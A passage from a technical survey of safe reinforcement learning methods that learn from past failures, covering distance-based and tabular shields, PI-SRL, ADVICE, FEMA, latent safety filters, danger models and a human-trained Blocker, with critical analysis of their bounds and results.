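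The actual number should usually be much lower, because mistakes can occur only where the agent goes and the action is unsafe. The numbers in a state also often depend on one another. If $k$ underlying numbers between 0 and 1 determine all $d$ of them, and no number in the state changes more than $C$ times as fast as the underlying ones, the same argument with smaller cubes in the $k$-dimensional space gives a limit of about $(C/r)^k$. With $k=3$, $C=2$ and $r=0.1$, the limit is about 8,000, whether the state has 4 numbers or 32.

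Bethell and colleagues tested the tabular shield on a simulated car whose goal tasks had 32 lidar readings. In the version with fixed obstacles, these readings depend on only five numbers (two for the car's position, one for its heading and two for the goal's position). In the version where the six obstacles also moved between episodes, the readings depend on 14 numbers, which give the positions of the goal and the six obstacles relative to the car. With $r=0.1$ and ignoring the constant $C$, the limit falls from $10^{32}$ accidents to $10^{14}$ for moving obstacles and to $10^5$ for fixed ones. Only $10^5$ is few enough to simulate.

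Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, found a more general reason to expect fewer effective dimensions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the states an agent reaches lie close to a surface with at most $2d_a+1$ dimensions, where $d_a$ is the number of values in an action, regardless of how many values the state has. In four simulated robot tasks, the estimated dimension was below this bound and far below the size of the state. In an artificial system with one control, it stayed at or below 3 as they increased the state from 3 values to 10.

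The theorem applies to short stretches of time from a fixed starting state, in a deterministic environment, with a very wide two-layer network as the policy. But a shield has to work during training, when random exploration can push the agent off this surface. The bound can also be too large to help. The simulated cheetah has six joint motors, which gives $2\times6+1=13$ dimensions, and $10^{13}$ accidents are still far too many.

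### Distances in high dimension

A distance threshold is useful only if similar situations are clearly closer together than dissimilar ones. With many independent variables, that difference can almost disappear.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved this for a fixed number of stored points and a new point chosen independently of them. Let $D_d$ be the distance from the new point to a random stored one when there are $d$ dimensions. If, for some $p>0$,

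$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D_d^{\,p}}{\mathbb{E}[D_d^{\,p}]}\right)\to0\quad\text{as } d\to\infty,$$

then for every $\varepsilon>0$

$$P\big(D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\big)\to1,$$

where $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the distances to the nearest and farthest stored points. In other words, if the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average, the nearest point ends up practically as far away as the farthest. Independent variables with the same distribution meet the condition, and so do some correlated ones.

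The effect appears with as few as ten dimensions. In simulations with a million evenly distributed points, the farthest point in one dimension was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest. This ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude by ten dimensions, and was only about 4 by twenty.

*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube of side 1, the median distance to the nearest point was 1.97 and the average distance between two points was 2.87. If those points were recorded mistakes with the same action, and new states were spread just as evenly, a shield with a distance threshold of 1 would block the action in fewer than one state in 500 million. A threshold of 1.97 would block it in half of all states, and a threshold of 2.87 would block it practically everywhere. The shield goes from blocking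 almost nothing to blocking the action almost everywhere within a narrow range of thresholds, and no threshold in that range picks out the states that resemble a mistake.

States in a real task are rarely spread like this. Beyer and colleagues also simulated points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space with many more dimensions, and the contrast between near and far points stayed about as strong as in two dimensions. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) cites the same condition from earlier work, that distances become alike only if the data have a high intrinsic dimension or the variables depend only weakly on one another. It also matters whether new points are independent of stored ones, and Beyer and colleagues note that distances remain meaningful if the data form tight clusters and each new point falls inside one. A car that keeps getting into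 trouble at the same junction may produce such clusters. However, they add that with more dimensions, a point has to match a stored one more closely to stay within a fixed distance, because every extra variable adds to the distance.

*The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives cases in which all the distances become nearly equal but the closest point is still very likely the right one, because the real differences grow fast enough compared with the noise. A shield that compares distances with one another could still find the right point in these cases, but one with a fixed threshold would need it set precisely between nearly equal values. Comparing distances has its own risk. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) describes hubs, a few points that can become the nearest neighbours of many others without being meaningfully similar to them. If a recorded mistake were a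 hub, the shield would apply it to many unrelated situations.

High dimension also makes the lookup slower. A program can find nearby mistakes by checking the whole list or by using an index that narrows the search. Beyer and colleagues argued from published tests that with 10 to 15 dimensions, checking the whole list was usually faster than using the indexes of the time.

### Remembering safe cases instead

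A database of mistakes treats every unfamiliar state as safe. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) instead presents Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), an algorithm that stores situations the agent has handled safely and treats any state far from all of them as risky. In risky states, PI-SRL hands control to a *baseline policy*, an existing controller that is safe but performs poorly.

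The memory, or *case base*, holds entries consisting of a state, an action and an estimate of the reward that follows. For each new state $s$, the program finds the nearest stored state by Euclidean distance and compares that distance with a threshold $\theta$:

$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j)<\theta \quad\text{(known)},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\quad\text{(unknown)}.\end{cases}$$

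García and Fernández call this the risk function, although it measures only familiarity. They choose $\theta$ by running the baseline policy and averaging the distance between consecutive states.

In the first stage, the algorithm copies the baseline policy into a case base that starts empty. In an unknown state, the baseline acts and the program stores that action as a new case. In a known state, the agent repeats the action of the nearest case. If the memory exceeds a limit, the program deletes the least used cases. After a few dozen episodes, the baseline rarely has to act.

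In the second stage, the agent looks for improvements by adding a small random change, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the stored action in known states. The baseline still takes over in unknown states. The program updates the case base only after episodes whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. It then replaces an old action if the new one led to a better result than expected, and adds the unknown states that the baseline got through.

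Both stages assume that nearby states need similar actions, a form of local generalization, and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Numbers in state / action | $\theta$ | Limit on cases | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 3 / 1 | 0.01 | 207 | hitting a wall or obstacle |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 / 1 | 0.02 | 12,572 | pole tilts too far or cart leaves track |
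| Hovering a helicopter | 12 / 4 | 0.3 | 49,735 | crash |
| Running a company | 12 / 10 | 100 | 513 | bankruptcy |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, more because of the units than the tasks. The car moves half a metre per step, so a threshold of 0.01 suggests that the program rescaled the car's position first.

The helicopter task shows why the threshold matters. García and Fernández first stored everything the baseline did over 100 episodes, which gave them 600,000 cases, but the resulting policy still crashed continually. It always took the action from the nearest case, however distant, so small errors built up and carried the helicopter into states unlike any stored case. PI-SRL used the baseline in such states while building its memory, and it learned to fly without crashing with fewer than a tenth as many cases. In the company task, though, storing everything worked about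 as well as PI-SRL.

In the second stage, safety traded off against reward. With low or medium values of $\sigma$, the car, the helicopter and the company never failed, but García and Fernández judged their performance weak. A higher value produced much better policies but also some failures. The car averaged 78.8 collisions over 500 parking attempts. The helicopter's average reward per episode rose to about −15,000 over 5,000 episodes, compared with −78,000 for the baseline and about −36,000 with medium $\sigma$. Raising $\sigma$ further led to more failures and lower rewards.

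García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods. One evolves neural networks and had won a 2009 helicopter competition, and the other learns the probability of failure from experience. In the helicopter task, the evolved networks earned slightly more reward than PI-SRL but crashed significantly more often. In the other three tasks, PI-SRL earned the highest reward, and some of its settings produced the fewest failures.

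The number of failures depended largely on how close the known states were to failure. In pole balancing, the reward favours keeping the pole upright and the cart in the middle, so learning moved the known region away from danger. In the high-$\sigma$ runs, 126 failures occurred in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 in the next 8,000. In parking, the shortest route passed close to an obstacle, so a better policy meant driving nearer to it. The baseline can't help if the first unknown state is already a crash, and García and Fernández acknowledge that the algorithm will often explore into failure if the known region borders directly on it.

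External disturbances can have the same effect. When García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the steering after the first stage, the car kept hitting the wall even with $\sigma=0$.

Because PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as risky, errors in the threshold have the opposite effect from those in a database of mistakes. If $\theta$ is too large, the agent relies on its memory in states it doesn't know well, and the algorithm misses dangers. If $\theta$ is too small, the baseline policy takes over unnecessarily and the agent learns little. The two methods also fail in opposite ways when states are described by so many numbers that no stored state seems close. A database of mistakes then allows everything, as happened with the tabular baseline that never activated, while PI-SRL keeps using the baseline policy. Murali and colleagues' rover also stays out of unfamiliar places, but its program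 requires a measured margin before it certifies a state, whereas PI-SRL requires only a similar case nearby.

This caution is possible only if a safe baseline exists, and García and Fernández note that not every task is guaranteed to have one. The database of mistakes was meant for agents that start with no knowledge of a safe baseline. PI-SRL also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never repeat a fatal change to an action. It stores no record of crashes, and since it learns only from its best episodes, it normally discards the ones that end in failure.

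Like the simpler shields, PI-SRL depends on its distance measure. García and Fernández chose tasks where Euclidean distance had already worked for other researchers. They point out that it doesn't suit many problems, and that a distance learned from data would be preferable.

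## Learned similarity between states and actions

As in the lorry example, two states can have almost identical readings but differ in danger, or have very different readings but both be dangerous. Readings that are irrelevant to the danger can also make similar states look different. In the goal tasks that Bethell and colleagues used, this happens to two imminent collisions with the same obstacle if the goal is ahead of the car in one and behind it in the other. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to measure distances that depend on danger rather than on raw differences between readings.

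### Embeddings and contrastive learning

An *embedding* is a learned function $\varphi$ that turns a state-action pair into a vector, usually with fewer numbers than the original. The shield measures the distance between two of these vectors, $\|\varphi(s,a)-\varphi(s',a')\|$, instead of between the raw states. Because the action is part of the input, the same state can be close to recorded mistakes when paired with one action and far from them when paired with another.

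One way to train an embedding is *contrastive learning*, which compares examples two at a time. Each comparison has a label $y$, which is 1 if the two examples should count as similar and 0 if they should not. If $D$ is the distance between their embeddings, the loss that Bethell and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L}=y\,D+(1-y)\max(0,\;m-D).$$

The first term pulls similar examples together, and the second pushes dissimilar ones away from each other until the distance between them is at least a margin $m$. With $m=1$, two similar examples at a distance of 0.6 have a loss of 0.6, which reaches zero only when they coincide. Two dissimilar examples at the same distance have a loss of 0.4, which reaches zero once they are 1 apart.

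The similarity labels determine what the learned distance measures. If all crashes are labelled similar, training moves the embeddings of a head-on collision and a reversing scrape closer together, although the two share little besides the outcome. The distance then measures how much two state-action pairs differ in danger, and a shield that uses it works much like a classifier.

### How ADVICE works

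Bethell and colleagues' shield, ADVICE, needs no model of the environment and no running measure of safety. It only needs to know how episodes end. It works as follows:

1. For the first 1,000 episodes, the agent trains without a shield while the program records its state-action pairs.
2. The program labels a pair *safe* if it was the first in its episode or led straight to success, such as reaching the goal. It labels a pair *unsafe* if it led straight to a crash. It treats all other pairs as inconclusive and leaves them out.
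3. The program compares every labelled pair with every other. Pairs with the same label count as similar, and pairs with different labels as dissimilar. It uses these comparisons to train a *contrastive autoencoder*, a network that compresses each pair into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the pair from it. The training loss combines the contrastive loss with the reconstruction error.
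4. From then on, the program embeds each action the agent chooses, together with the current state, and finds the five nearest labelled pairs. The action passes if at least $K$ of the five are safe. $K$ starts at 4.
5. If the action fails, the program tests a grid of alternative actions in the same way. Among those that pass, it picks the one with the highest expected reward according to the agent's own estimates.
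6. If no alternative passes, the agent executes its original action.

The program may also change $K$ after every episode, keeping it between 3 and 5. It compares $\mu_r$, the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a crash, with $\mu_d$, the share of the last 25. With $\sigma_d=\sqrt{\mu_d(1-\mu_d)}$, it raises $K$ by one if $\mu_r>\mu_d+\sigma_d$ and lowers it by one if $\mu_r<\mu_d-\sigma_d$. For example, if $\mu_d=0.2$, then $\sigma_d=0.4$, and $K$ rises when at least two of the last three episodes ended in a crash.

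As printed, the rule for lowering $K$ can't work for an agent that crashes in at most half of its episodes, because $\mu_d-\sigma_d$ is then zero or negative. In one of the paper's examples, $K$ falls when $\mu_r$ equals the lower threshold, so the program probably treats negative thresholds as zero and lowers $K$ after three episodes without a crash. The lengths of the two windows had little effect on the number of crashes.

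An episode can last 1,000 steps, but usually only its first and last state-action pairs get a label. A thousand episodes therefore give at most about 2,000 labelled pairs, though these still allow some 2 million comparisons. The safe examples come from starts and successful finishes, so they include few near misses. The unsafe examples contain only the last action before each crash. Shperberg and colleagues had already pointed out that the real mistake may come much earlier, and by the time a pair resembles one recorded just before a crash, braking may no longer help.

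The last step also switches the shield off where the danger seems greatest, when no action looks safe. Bethell and colleagues argue that the action with the highest expected reward is then the best option. But the neighbours provide more information than a pass or a fail, so the program could instead choose the action with the most safe neighbours. That would be closer to choosing the least risky action, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest for such states.

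### How well ADVICE works

Bethell and colleagues compared ADVICE with five other methods on Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. One was plain DDPG, and another was DDPG with the tabular shield, which never intervened. DDPG-Lag and reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) both penalise unsafe behaviour and adjust the penalty during training. The fifth was a conservative safety critic, a network designed to err towards overestimating risk.

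ADVICE reduced crashes by about half compared with the earlier methods. DDPG-Lag reduced them by less, and RCPO and the safety critic made only a small difference. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to crash signals being rare, since the agent receives one only when an episode ends badly.

These figures exclude the crashes that occurred while ADVICE collected its training data without a shield. The main plots start at episode 1,000, with every method's crash count reset to zero, and the earlier crashes appear only in an appendix. If an unshielded agent crashed at a constant rate, halving that rate in the second 1,000 episodes would reduce the total over 2,000 episodes by only a quarter. Switching the shield on earlier avoids some of the initial crashes, but the autoencoder then has less data and the shield prevents fewer crashes afterwards.

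An engineer can avoid the unshielded phase by reusing a shield from a similar environment. Bethell and colleagues trained a shield where the obstacles moved between episodes and used it where they formed a fixed wall. The reused shield cut crashes by more than half over 1,000 episodes. RCPO, the tabular shield and the safety critic all did clearly worse. The car and its sensors were the same in both environments, so the test shows transfer to a new layout rather than to a new kind of danger.

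ADVICE earned less reward than the other methods. The agent with ADVICE learned to drive around the wall of obstacles, which lost reward because the reward function penalises any movement away from the goal. Plain DDPG steered through a gap in the wall. In the task with moving obstacles, doubling the time limit to 2,000 steps brought ADVICE's reward close to that of the other methods. Training with ADVICE also took longer, at 12 or 24 hours per run depending on the task, compared with 3 to 5 hours for the others.

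Bethell and colleagues also derive a bound on how often ADVICE misjudges a pair:

$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between any safe and any unsafe pair in the embedding, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of random noise, which is assumed to be Gaussian. With $\gamma=1$, the bound is 13.5% for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.03% for $\sigma=0.25$.

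The proof adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the distance from the nearest safe pair and again to the distance from the nearest unsafe one. If the two noise terms are independent, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, but the proof uses $\sigma^2$. Correcting this raises the two figures to 37% and 1.8%.

The assumptions are a more serious problem. Since $\gamma$ is a minimum over all the training data, a single safe pair that coincides with an unsafe one makes $\gamma$ zero and the bound 100%. The proof also assumes that, apart from noise, a new pair lies closer to its own class than to the other by at least $\gamma$. Whether this holds for unfamiliar pairs is the main thing to establish about a learned shield. According to a second theorem, more varied data reduce the error, but the theorem assumes that variety widens the margin.

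No embedding can correct errors caused by information missing from the state. In the goal tasks, the state consists only of 32 lidar readings and does not include the car's speed. A car moving slowly towards an obstacle can produce the same readings as one moving quickly, so ADVICE has to treat them alike when they take the same action.

### Steering away from past failures

*Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) presents Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA), a memory that influences the agent's choice of action without forbidding any action. FEMA stores a fixed number of steps from the end of every episode in which a robot fell or crashed, so unlike ADVICE, it keeps part of the run-up to an accident.

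For each stored step, the program adds up the discounted rewards from that step until the failure. If the robot earns a positive reward for each step it stays upright, a low sum mostly means the fall is close. One network embeds the state, another embeds the action, and a third combines the two into a joint embedding. A fourth network, the *risk head*, predicts the rescaled negative of this sum from the joint embedding. Training all four networks on this prediction shapes the embedding without comparing similar and dissimilar examples.

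The memory contains only failures, so the risk head never trains on safe behaviour. It can learn to rank actions by how bad the outcome was in similar cases, but it cannot learn to identify an action as safe.

At every step, the agent draws 5 or 10 candidate actions from its policy. The program retrieves stored failures whose state embedding lies within a distance threshold of the current one, typically 0.03 to 0.10, and keeps those with the lowest rewards. It then gives each candidate $i$ a score

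$$S_i=D_i-\lambda\,\rho_i,$$

where $D_i$ is the combined distance from the candidate's joint embedding to those of the retrieved failures, $\rho_i$ is the predicted risk and $\lambda$ sets how much that risk counts. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score. If all the candidates are dangerous, it still executes one of them. FEMA is therefore not a shield, and it can't guarantee that a similar mistake won't happen again. On the other hand, it never runs out of allowed actions.

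Miao added FEMA to three learning algorithms, PPO, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and CrossQ, and tested them on four simulated walking robots. The table gives the improvement in sample efficiency, measured against the best average reward that the same algorithm reached without FEMA:

| Robot | SAC | PPO | CrossQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 34% | 2% | 49% |
| Walker2d | 62% | 45% | 47% |
| Hopper | 45% | 25% | 51% |
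| Ant | 18% | 12% | 8% |

The gains average 33% but vary widely. PPO hardly learned the Humanoid task with or without FEMA. Its best average reward rose from 903 to 1,103 with FEMA, while SAC reached 5,291 without it. CrossQ had little to gain on the Ant task, because the robot easily reached the maximum episode length without FEMA.

Miao also tested EMAC, an earlier method whose memory isn't specifically for failures. Miao writes that EMAC performed poorly on all four robots, although its best average reward on Walker2d was higher than plain SAC's. SAC with FEMA beat EMAC on every robot.

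Miao reports rewards and episode lengths but not the number of falls. The episode lengths suggest, though, that FEMA prevented some. On Humanoid, between training steps 200,000 and 300,000, episodes lasted an average of 829 steps for CrossQ with FEMA and 431 for CrossQ alone, out of a maximum of 1,000. Those 100,000 steps therefore contained about 121 episodes with FEMA and 232 without it. At most 43% of the episodes without FEMA can have lasted the full 1,000 steps, because the average was 431, so at least 132 ended early. Even if every episode with FEMA had ended in a fall, there would have been only about 121 falls.

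Miao also trained a two-legged robot to climb stairs with 10-centimetre steps, using PPO and 4,096 simulated copies in parallel. The policy trained with FEMA brought a real robot to the top in about seven seconds. The policy from plain PPO performed so poorly in a second simulator that Miao didn't try it on the real robot. The test shows that a policy trained with FEMA can work on hardware, but Miao compared the two methods only in simulation.

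A learned embedding still requires choosing a distance threshold. On Hopper with SAC, a threshold of 0.01 retrieved too few failures and slowed early learning, while 0.50 made the robot so cautious that its best reward was well below what it reached with 0.03. Drawing more candidate actions didn't reliably help. Updating the memory after every 200 or 300 failures instead of every 100 hurt performance later in training.

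### How far one failure should reach

A single mistake can't settle which situations are similar, as an example in *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. A robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, close to the edge of a table, and a person says, "Not there." The objection might concern the laptop or the edge. Moving the laptop to the middle of the table would make the original spot acceptable in the first case but not in the second. A learned distance has to give more weight to one of these features, and choosing which one requires further examples or prior knowledge.

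Zhang and colleagues' experiments with learned answers were mostly disappointing. In one simulation, a robot arm had to empty a container and sometimes needed a different grip for slippery objects. A memory based on an earlier method called NAPPING completed 40 of 48 tasks, and one that used the three nearest past cases completed 39. The best possible result was 43. Zhang's team points out that the test could hardly distinguish between the memories, because it had only two possible repairs and a handful of distinct situations.

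They also tried to learn when a remembered repair applied. In a replay of 48 situations, this method completed 32 tasks, compared with 41 for NAPPING. The learned method completed fewer because it withheld repairs that would have worked. In two further studies with success criteria fixed in advance, learned embeddings of where a correction applies did not outperform simple baselines.

The version that worked best relies only on memory when a past case is almost identical to the present one. Otherwise, it combines memory with explicit rules and a simple learned predictor. In simulated tasks about where objects belong, it did better than nearest-neighbour memory in both new and repeated situations. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about safety.

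In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-6-Astra controlled simulated robot arms directly and rewrote its own notes after each training episode. The notes mixed general lessons with positions from earlier attempts. On one benchmark, the finished notes raised the model's success rate from 46.7% to 81.7% over 510 test episodes.

In 41 of the 93 failures that remained, at least a quarter of the arm movements ended within a centimetre of a stored position. Of these, 27 occurred in tasks where the layout never changed. Successful episodes in those tasks copied old positions even more, with a median of 76% of movements, so copying was not in itself the mistake. When the robot had to tighten a nut, all 6 failures and all 14 successes placed more than half of their movements near stored positions. Being close to a past success therefore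 didn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. A possible reason, based on one of the model's notes about inserting a peg, is that almost identical pickup positions could leave the peg sitting differently in the gripper.

In unfamiliar layouts, the robot copied a median of only 11% of its movements in successful episodes, and it succeeded slightly more often than in familiar layouts. Yao and colleagues credit this success to the written lessons about procedure, checking and recovery, which don't depend on where the objects are.

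### Similarity inside a world model

A *world model* is a network that embeds a robot's observations and predicts how the embedding will change after each action. *Latent safety filters* use these embeddings to check whether an action is safe. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a classifier identifies embeddings that represent failure, and a second network is trained on futures the world model predicts to estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure. Such a filter can intervene well before the last action leading to a failure.

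*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed classifier with a measure of similarity to one example. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. The filter embeds the image and steers the robot away from anything too similar. This is close to the original idea of recording one mistake and blocking others like it.

The world model's own embeddings were a poor basis for comparison, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a *projector*, an additional network that converts them into vectors whose similarity reflects the true positions of the objects. They then set the similarity threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out examples of similar images to ensure that a new example from the same distribution is recognised with a chosen probability.

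In a simulation with a car, the filter allowed 48% of unsafe states without the projector and 8% with it. (The paper calls these false positive rates, but its other figures imply that they count unsafe states judged safe.) From safe starting positions, the complete filter's own policy avoided the forbidden area in 92% of runs, about as often as a filter trained for one fixed area. The calibration guarantee covers only the similarity measure, so errors in looking ahead can still cause failures.

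On a real robot arm sweeping small objects, the filter kept them out of forbidden regions almost all the time. But training the projector required many images labelled with object positions, and the method handles only outcomes like those in the world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that outside that data, a world model can also hallucinate, so the filter bases its decisions on futures that won't happen.

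Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how well different embeddings separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Because two recorded situations almost never have the same embedding, they faced the exact-match problem again. They therefore grouped similar embeddings and actions into cells and calculated the share of safe actions whose cell also contained an unsafe one. To block every recorded unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also block all of these safe ones.

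In their test, a ball had to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a block that was visible only in the camera images. They compared embeddings from an ordinary world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate network trained only on safety labels. They also built 600 pairs of scenes in which the ball and the action were the same but the block was in a different place, so the action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

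| Embedding | Safe actions in mixed cells | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 72% |

The last three columns show results for filters that use a trained classifier instead of the cells, each calibrated to allow about 2% of unsafe actions. Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate network reduced the wall and block figures to 6% and 1%.

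The ordinary world model's embeddings kept almost no information about the block. The distance between its embeddings of the two scenes in a pair was about 0.001% of the distance between those of typical unsafe scenes from different pairs. A world model is trained to predict its own next embedding, and it can do this well while discarding an object that matters for safety. No distance threshold can restore that information.

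Calibration did not reveal the problem either. All three filters met the 2% target for unsafe actions overall, but the filter using the ordinary world model allowed 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 3% for the separate network. The target also applies only to actions like the random ones in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

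## Classifiers and safety critics trained on failures

A program can use the stored cases to train a neural network that predicts whether an action is safe. The network accepts any state and action as input, so it doesn't need an exact match or a close neighbour among them, and it can block mistakes the agent has never made. But it can be wrong even about failures in its training data, so it can't guarantee that the agent will never repeat a mistake.

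### The parametric shield

Shperberg and colleagues proposed such a network, the *parametric shield*, alongside the tabular one, and later built it for their driving study. Its output $S_\theta(s,a)$ lies between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, here with $N$ safe and $N$ unsafe examples:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{\text{safe}}\log S_\theta(s,a)-\frac1N\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\log\big(1-S_\theta(s,a)\big).$$

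An output of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the pair is safe and 2.30 if it is unsafe. (Both papers omit the minus signs, without which training would favour wrong answers.)

Failures are rare, so a network can easily achieve a low loss without learning anything useful. If 1% of pairs are unsafe and the program samples them at random, a network that outputs 0.99 for every pair has an average loss of 0.06. Shperberg and colleagues therefore kept safe and unsafe examples in two separate buffers and drew equal numbers from each at every update. The best constant output is then 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69, so the network must distinguish safe pairs from unsafe ones to achieve a low loss.

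Equal sampling also changes what the output means. Suppose the readings leave out the car's speed, so the same pair is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe. If this pair makes up the same share of both buffers, the network learns to output 0.5. But if only 1% of all pairs are unsafe, this one is unsafe only 1% of the time. A shield that forbids everything below 0.5 therefore blocks every pair with above-average risk, however small that risk is. Lowering the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more mistakes through.

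The network stays the same size and responds equally fast however many failures the agent has had, and it produces an output for every state. In the driving study, it did better than plain PPO in most scenarios. But it can raise false alarms, and it can allow a recorded mistake to happen again. Because the same weights must fit every training example, the network may never fit an unusual failure, or a later update may undo what it learned about an earlier one.

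Shperberg and colleagues suggested a *hybrid shield* that combines a table with a classifier. One way to write it is

$$S_{\text{hybrid}}(s,a)=S_{\mathcal T}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf 1[S_\theta(s,a)\ge c],$$

where $S_{\mathcal T}$ is the tabular shield and the second factor is 1 if the classifier's output reaches the threshold $c$ and 0 otherwise. In a discrete environment, the table prevents exact repeats and the classifier covers similar mistakes. In a continuous one, the table never finds a match, so $S_{\mathcal T}$ is always 1 and the hybrid behaves exactly like the classifier alone. A table with a distance threshold would at least limit the number of accidents, at the price of more false alarms. Shperberg and colleagues left the design of a hybrid for continuous spaces to future work.

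### How networks forget failures

Further training can make a network forget something it once learned if the new data no longer contain it, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game. A player's position on a hill is a number between 0 and 1. Each move shifts it by 0.01 left or right, plus some noise. Higher positions earn more reward, but the player dies by going past either end.

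The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action. It soon learned to avoid falling, but with more training it came to always move right, over the edge. Once the agent stopped falling, its training data contained fewer and fewer falls, and nothing kept its reward estimates low near the edge. Replaying the falls more often during training did not help.

Lipton and colleagues' solution was a second network, the danger model $F(s)$, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next $k$ steps. After each catastrophe, the program put the last $k$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. Half of the danger model's training examples came from each. The DQN's training target then included a penalty for danger:

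$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $k=5$ and $\lambda=40$, the agents on the hill stopped dying within 14 games.

The danger model only discourages risky actions, so the agent may still take them if the reward is high enough. Agents with the danger model scored more in both *Seaquest* and *Asteroids*, two Atari games, but died less only in *Asteroids*; in *Seaquest* they died about as often. Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, a perfect danger model lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda=40$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, this limit is 0.4, so a large penalty is certain to be harmless only if the best policy is almost never in danger.

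The danger buffer kept every dangerous state, which was practical because catastrophes were rare. The network has a constant size, but training it without forgetting still requires a growing store of failures, much like the table it replaced.

Another way to prevent forgetting is to stop updating the safety network. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) did this in *Trial without Error* with the *Blocker*, an image classifier that copies a human overseer. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones before they took effect. The Blocker then learned from these decisions, so it needed no real accidents. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophic actions, even if that caused false alarms, and let it oversee the rest of the training.

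They invented a catastrophe for each game. In *Pong*, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders*, shooting one's own barriers. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker they caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one previously trained to seek them out.

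For comparison, Saunders and colleagues heavily penalised some agents for catastrophes without blocking them, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. A test in Pong suggested that forgetting was the reason. An agent that was still learning behind the Blocker attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and it fell to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

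### Which action was the mistake?

A shield that learns from accidents also needs to know which action to blame. Shperberg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chain of states:

$$s_1\to s_2\to s_3\to\cdots\to s_n.$$

From $s_1$ onwards, every available action leads to the next state in the chain, so the crash at $s_n$ is already unavoidable in $s_1$. The mistake was the action that led to $s_1$. If the program instead stores the action taken in $s_{n-1}$, forbidding that action doesn't prevent the crash, because every alternative also leads to $s_n$.

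Blaming the last action can make things worse. Suppose the car in the lorry example, which needs 10 metres to stop, starts braking when the gap is 8 metres and hits the lorry at about 4.5 metres per second. The mistake was braking too late, but the last action before the crash was braking. A classifier trained on that record could learn to forbid braking close to a lorry.

Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only catastrophes that the agent could still prevent at the last moment. They point out that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

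Lipton and colleagues' danger model covers earlier mistakes by labelling the last $k$ states before each catastrophe as dangerous. The right $k$ depends on the task. Five steps were enough on the hill, but when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, some runs with a short window still had many failures. In these runs, the model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues increased $k$ to 20. A longer window gives earlier warnings but also labels more harmless states as dangerous.

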